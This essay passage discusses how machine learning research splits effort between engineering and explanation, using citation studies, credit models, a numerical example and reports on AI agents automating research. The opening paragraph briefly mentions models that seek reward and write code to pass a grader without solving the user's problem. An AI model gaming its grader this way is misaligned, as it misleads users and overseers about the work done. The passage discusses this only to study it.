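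How much an explanation advances capabilities depends on the question it answers. Knowing why Adam beats simpler optimisers would mostly help people who want cheaper training. Some advocates of a science of deep learning leave such questions out of their safety research for that reason, and because many others already study them. Knowing why a model comes to seek reward bears more directly on safety, but it also has commercial value, because a model that writes code to pass its grader instead of solving the user's problem is a worse product.

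## How should the field divide its effort between the two aims?

Researchers can agree that explanations help to make AI safe and still disagree about how many people should look for them. Individual researchers or their employers choose which projects to work on, and their choices depend on what conferences accept, what funders and companies pay for, and what people enjoy. Whether this produces a good division of effort depends on how much one more person would add to each kind of work.

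### What influential papers value

Highly cited papers give some idea of what the field rewards. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues took the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. A team of six read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked the sentences that presented some quality as desirable in research. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights, added other values as they found them, and ended with 59 values and more than 3,500 marked sentences.

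Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of the papers, followed by generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). As a check, two people marked 40% of the papers separately and agreed on 87% of their decisions. Most values are absent from most sentences, so two people would often agree by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was moderate, at 0.45 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more closely on which values were the most common.

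An influential paper counted toward the 96% if any of the sentences examined praised performance, even if the paper's aim was explanation rather than engineering. One of the examples that Birhane and colleagues print has an explanatory aim, since it says it is worth examining why a method performs so well. Generalisation usually meant doing well on several datasets or tasks, so it overlaps with performance. An interest in performance also doesn't imply an interest in practical use, since 68% of the papers didn't mention any need in society and only 4% rigorously justified a connection to one.

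*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a feedback loop in which the emphasis on performance leads later researchers to emphasize it too. This is plausible, but a sample of successful papers can't establish it. People cite a method whenever they use it, so methods may get more citations than explanations even if reviewers treat both fairly.

### Rewarding experiments that improve nothing

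Nakkiran and Belkin (2022) argue in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning* that reviewers do not treat the two aims fairly, because the main conferences welcome theorems and better systems but have no proper place for an experiment that provides neither. When they wrote, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had no subject area for such work, did not ask for it in their calls for papers, and gave reviewers no guidelines for judging it. Reviewers therefore asked experimenters for a theoretical justification or better performance.

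Nakkiran and Belkin think the field can't rely on theorems alone. Real networks are too complex for present mathematics, and some of the objects involved, such as natural images, have no exact definition. Without a definition, researchers can't prove theorems about natural images, but they can still train a network on photographs and observe the results.

They propose a subject area for the experimental science of machine learning, with its own best-paper award. It would exclude papers that are mainly theory or mainly applications, since those already have conferences of their own. They describe five kinds of paper that would belong:

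- An experiment with a surprising result, even if its authors can't explain it. Zhang and colleagues' training on random labels would fit.
- A general conjecture that covers many experiments, as Kepler's laws covered observations of the planets.
- A refinement of a known effect, which might find its cause, extend it to new settings or refute an earlier claim about it.
- A precise version of something that researchers already believe, with a test of whether it is true.
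- A new way of measuring what happens in a network.

"Surprising" needs a definition, because deep learning has no accepted theory for a result to contradict. Nakkiran and Belkin call an experiment surprising if a reasonable fraction of experts would predict its result wrongly, by which they mean closer to 20% than to 99%. A reviewer can also ask whether most experts would have believed the opposite result just as readily, in which case the paper settles an open question. Nakkiran and Belkin want reviewers to give authors the benefit of the doubt, since publishing an unsurprising experiment does little harm and suppressing a surprising one may do a lot.

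Their account of the conferences' rules is easy to check, but they rely largely on what people in the field already say about how reviewers behave. They don't compare acceptance rates for explanatory and engineering papers. Conferences do accept some explanatory work, including papers on double descent, grokking and lottery tickets.

*Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann et al., 2024) cites this complaint and also argues that researchers present most machine learning experiments as confirmatory when they should count as exploratory. Exploratory research looks for hypotheses, while confirmatory research tests a hypothesis fixed beforehand. Someone who tries twenty designs, then writes up the best one with an explanation of why it was bound to win, has done exploratory research and has not yet tested that explanation.

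Each proposal depends on the other. If conferences reward surprising experiments but nobody gets credit for repeating them, the literature will fill up with chance results. Researchers will also go on presenting exploratory work as tests if conferences reward only confirmation.

### Who pays for explanatory work?

Conferences can give researchers credit, but researchers also need money for salaries and computing time. In the survey by Birhane and colleagues, the share of influential papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. When funding is also counted, 79% of the later papers had some tie to a company. A company can sell a better system, but a published explanation is often just as useful to its competitors.

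Charities and governments have less reason to care about that. Simon and colleagues name two organisations that help connect the physicists working on deep learning: the Simons collaboration on the physics of learning and neural computation, and an institute for AI and fundamental physics funded by the US National Science Foundation. The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing has supported statistical work on the same questions through collaborations and seminars. Physics centres such as the one at Aspen hold regular meetings.

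This support matters most for theory that needs little computing power. It can't easily pay for experiments on the largest models, which only a few companies can train. Some of those companies pay for explanatory work, including that of the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but both teams have moved towards research with more immediate uses.

### How ambition can spread scientists out

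Philip Kitcher, who also defended the view that explanation is unification, modelled the choice between approaches in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose that a group of chemists wants to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess and build models. Let p₁(n) be the chance that the X-ray method succeeds when n people use it, and p₂(m) the chance that model building succeeds with m people. Each extra person raises the chance of success, but by less than the person before. If the two methods can't both succeed, the chance that somebody finds the structure is

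p₁(n) + p₂(m).

This sum is usually largest when some people work on each method, even if one method is clearly more promising.

Chemists who care only about the truth may not divide themselves this way, because if each picks the method that is more likely to work, they may all pick the same one. If they instead want a prize, and everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to win it, each person's chance is p₁(n)/n with X-rays and p₂(m)/m with models. Crowding lowers each person's odds of winning, so some chemists try the less promising method. Kitcher concluded that a community of ambitious scientists can divide its work better than one made up of selfless scientists.

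Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) examines how scientists assign credit for discoveries. Whoever makes a discovery first gets nearly all the credit, and someone who makes it a month later gets almost none, even if both worked equally hard. Strevens defends this rule because society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing. Since credit follows the benefit to society, the rule draws people to the approach most likely to succeed first, while leaving some reason to try another.

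Strevens's defence works when the approaches compete for one result. A benchmark is such a competition, because engineers have little use for the second-best method once they can download the best. But an explanation of why a method works doesn't lose its value when someone else gets a higher score. If reviewers ask explanatory papers for better scores, as Nakkiran and Belkin say they do, they are judging explanations by a standard that suits competing methods.

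### An example with 100 researchers

A simple model shows how individual choices can lead to a poor division of effort. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a field has 100 researchers. If n of them do engineering and m look for explanations, their work is worth

0.9(1 − e^(−0.05n)) and 0.6(1 − e^(−0.05m)).

The benefits of engineering and explanation can be added together, unlike the chances in Kitcher's example, because both kinds of work can succeed. Engineering can produce a benefit of at most 0.9, and explanation at most 0.6. In both, the first researchers to join add the most. For example, the first 20 engineers add 0.57, and the next 20 add only 0.21.

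The total is greatest when one more person would add the same amount to either side. The rates at which the two returns grow are 0.045e^(−0.05n) and 0.03e^(−0.05m), and these are equal when

n − m = 20 ln(0.9/0.6) ≈ 8.1.

With 100 people, that means about 54 engineers and 46 explainers.

If each researcher joins whichever group has the larger return per head, as Kitcher's prize-seekers do, they stop moving when the averages are equal, at about 63 engineers and 37 explainers. Everyone then gets about 0.0137 and has no reason to switch. Moving one engineer to explanation would still raise the field's total, because one more explainer would add 0.0046 and one fewer engineer would reduce it by only 0.0020. Nobody makes that move because researchers compare the groups' average returns, while the field's total depends on what the next member of each group would add.

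| Engineers | Explainers | Value of engineering | Value of explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 37 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 1.37 |
| 54 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 1.38 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 1.35 |

When people choose sides for themselves, the total here is less than 1% below what the best split would give. Any split with between about 40 and 63 engineers does nearly as well as the best, and only a very uneven one lowers the total much. A funder therefore doesn't need to find the exact optimum, but does need to notice if one side has almost nobody on it.

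Several assumptions behind the table could be wrong. Explanations sometimes make engineering more productive, as the rules for hyperparameter transfer did, and engineers supply the phenomena that others explain. When this happens, the total return isn't simply the sum of the two, and neglecting either aim does more harm than the table suggests. Researchers also differ in what they are good at. Finally, adding the two returns requires a common unit, which is hard to agree on when some researchers value understanding for its own sake and others value only its uses.

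### Incentives and taste

In the alchemy speech and afterwards, Rahimi and Recht argued that researchers chase scores because the field rewards them for it. In the example, this would mean that explainers receive less credit than their work deserves. If they receive a third of what they deserve, and researchers choose the work that earns them the most credit, the field ends up with about 97 engineers and 3 explainers. The true total falls to 0.98, 29% below the best possible total.

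Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has the opposite worry. They expect curiosity-driven basic science to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. They think one more researcher should probably move towards practical problems. They also see a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including themselves, towards elaborate and intellectually satisfying techniques when a simple one would do. If the appeal of explanation makes it seem three times as rewarding as it is, people settle at about 28 engineers and 72 explainers, and the total falls by 9%.

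The same distortion does less harm in this direction because, with these numbers, people who follow the average return already lean towards engineering. If explanation had the higher ceiling, the result would be reversed, so the example can't show which complaint is actually more serious. It does show that each side is making two claims, one about what attracts researchers and one about what another researcher would add, and that someone can be right about what attracts researchers but wrong about which aim needs more of them.

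The complaints are also about different people. Rahimi and Recht were speaking to all of machine learning, while Nanda's team was writing mainly for people who study the insides of networks because they want AI to be safe. Advice to become more practical could be right for a student who would otherwise spend a year on the structure of a toy network, but useless to one who would spend it raising an image classifier's score by half a point, because that work is already practical.

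### What evidence would show which side is right?

Deciding how to divide effort requires evidence about what one more person or project would add to each aim. Counting papers or citations would not settle the question, because equal average output doesn't mean the split is right. At 63 to 37 in the example, the average engineer and the average explainer produce the same amount, yet the field has too many engineers.

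Most funders have more good applications than money, so a funder could draw lots among equally rated proposals near the funding cutoff and compare what the winners and losers produced. The results would show roughly what a little more money buys in explanatory work and in engineering. The funder would have to wait years, since explanations can take a long time to become useful, and would have to define the two categories in advance. Hindsight and TRACES reached opposite conclusions about the sources of innovation partly because they sorted research differently.

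Whether rewards or tastes are pushing people is a separate question, and it needs different evidence:

- A conference could send reviewers two versions of an explanatory paper that differ only in whether the method also raises a score. If the version with the gain gets much better ratings, reviewers are judging explanations as engineering.
- Researchers with permanent jobs or unrestricted grants can do more or less what they like. If they move towards explanation when they get this freedom, incentives had been holding them back. If they then produce little that anyone else can use, Nanda's worry is justified as well.
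- Researchers could record which projects they would choose if every project were certain to lead to a publication. This is cheap to do, but people may not predict their own choices well.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) applies a scheme like Birhane's to many more papers and leaves the link between values and citations or funding for later work. Studying that link would help show which values the field rewards. But Birhane and colleagues warn that automatic methods tend to detect obvious values and miss subtler ones.

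A few cases give hints about the returns to each aim. In metric learning, years of competition produced much less improvement than the papers reported, and the advantage of new optimisers shrank when Wen and colleagues tuned the old one properly. One more engineer in those areas was probably adding little. The rules for hyperparameter transfer grew out of the work of a few small groups and are now used in training large models. These cases support Rahimi and Recht's position. But Nanda's team learned little from months of improving sparse autoencoders, and theorists spent years on very wide networks that don't learn features. Somebody picked out each of these cases because it was striking, so they are poor evidence about the typical project.

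The case for more explanatory work seems stronger at the main conferences than in interpretability. Explanatory papers at the conferences have had to compete under rules written for theorems and methods. Interpretability researchers already have a community that values understanding, and for more of them, studying another toy network may add little. Even in interpretability, Nanda's team would keep some undirected research.

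### What automated research changes

All these arguments assume that people do the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much of it the company's AI agents now do. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were assigned that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they assigned, so some of the gain may come from choosing more suitable ones.

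AI agents' results vary a lot between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

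The change is also large by other measures. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. METR couldn't run a controlled experiment, and the gain may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

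Clear goals are much more common in engineering than in explanation. An agent can try a thousand changes to a network and keep those that lower the loss, which is the process Donoho described, only faster. Judging whether an explanation is right takes more than a score, because someone has to think of rival explanations and design an experiment to distinguish between them.

Suppose that, in the example with 100 researchers, agents make each engineer three times as productive and leave explainers as they were. The value of engineering becomes 0.9(1 − e^(−0.15n)), and the best split shifts, perhaps unexpectedly, from 54 engineers and 46 explainers to about 33 and 67, because fewer engineers can now do nearly everything that engineering can do. If the ceiling on the value of engineering also doubles, to 1.8, the best split is still only about 36 and 64.

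But researchers who choose between the aims by the average return per person would still split into about 64 engineers and 36 explainers, almost the same as before. The average return per engineer would be as high as ever, even though the last thirty engineers added almost nothing. In this example, automation increases the loss from the wrong split to about 5% of the best possible total.

If agents triple the productivity of explainers instead, the best split is about 72 engineers and 28 explainers. The best split therefore depends on which work agents speed up more, and the evidence on that is mixed. Much explanatory research consists of training small networks, removing a part and comparing the results, and agents that can manage training runs are well suited to it. They may soon run these ablations without taking any of the researcher's time, and authors will then have little excuse for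 leaving them out.

### When testing becomes the bottleneck

Making one stage of research faster moves the delay to another. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists about their use of AI. The scientists said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and wanted better ways to check what AI produces. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not yet do well.

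The survey covered scientists in general, many of whom have to grow cells or wait for telescope time. Deep learning researchers can test most ideas on a computer, so the backlog should be easier to clear. Some of it will remain, because testing a hypothesis about very large models still requires a very large model, or a good reason to trust results from a small one. Computing time would then be scarcer than ideas, and explanations that show researchers which experiments they can skip would become more valuable.

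Theorists also have to spend time checking their results. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer can check. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A formal proof removes this kind of mistake from a theorem about networks, but someone still has to check whether the theorem's assumptions hold for real networks. Much of deep learning theory has gone wrong by relying on assumptions that don't.

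AI may also influence which questions people ask. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Scientists exploring research directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate. They followed up on its answers after only about a third of requests, though more often when the task needed more expertise. A model trained on the field's literature might well suggest more of what that literature already contains. If so, the preference for performance that Birhane and colleagues found could persist after the researchers who held it are gone.

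### Will AI understand itself before people do?

Some researchers argue that if AI will soon work out how deep learning works, people who spend their careers on the question are wasting their time. Simon and colleagues disagree for three reasons. First, theory is already useful, so progress made now will bring benefits before any such AI arrives. Second, an AI working alone is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly, and breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI. Third, people need a theory they can understand if they are to oversee AI systems.

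The answer about people working with AI is the weakest, because it is a forecast of a quantity that is changing fast. Agents' success on half-day tasks at OpenAI more than doubled in seven months. Building a mathematical theory of training is also the kind of problem on which AI has recently done well, since a computer can verify the theory's statements and inexpensive experiments can test its predictions. The point about near-term uses is sounder, but it gives little support to a theorist whose project needs twenty years, because it applies only to work that will be useful soon.

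The argument from oversight doesn't depend on a forecast. Suppose an AI system produces a correct theory of how such systems acquire their goals, but no person can follow it. People would then have to rely on the system's own report of whether it is safe, which the theory was meant to help them avoid. By de Regt's standard, they would have a theory without understanding. Someone would still have to simplify the theory, test its predictions in cases the system did not choose, and teach it to others. The people best able to do this would be those who had already been working on the problem.

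That is a reason to keep a group of people who are good at explanation, even if machines do most of the discovering. The group doesn't have to be large, and in the example the first few explainers are worth far more than the last.
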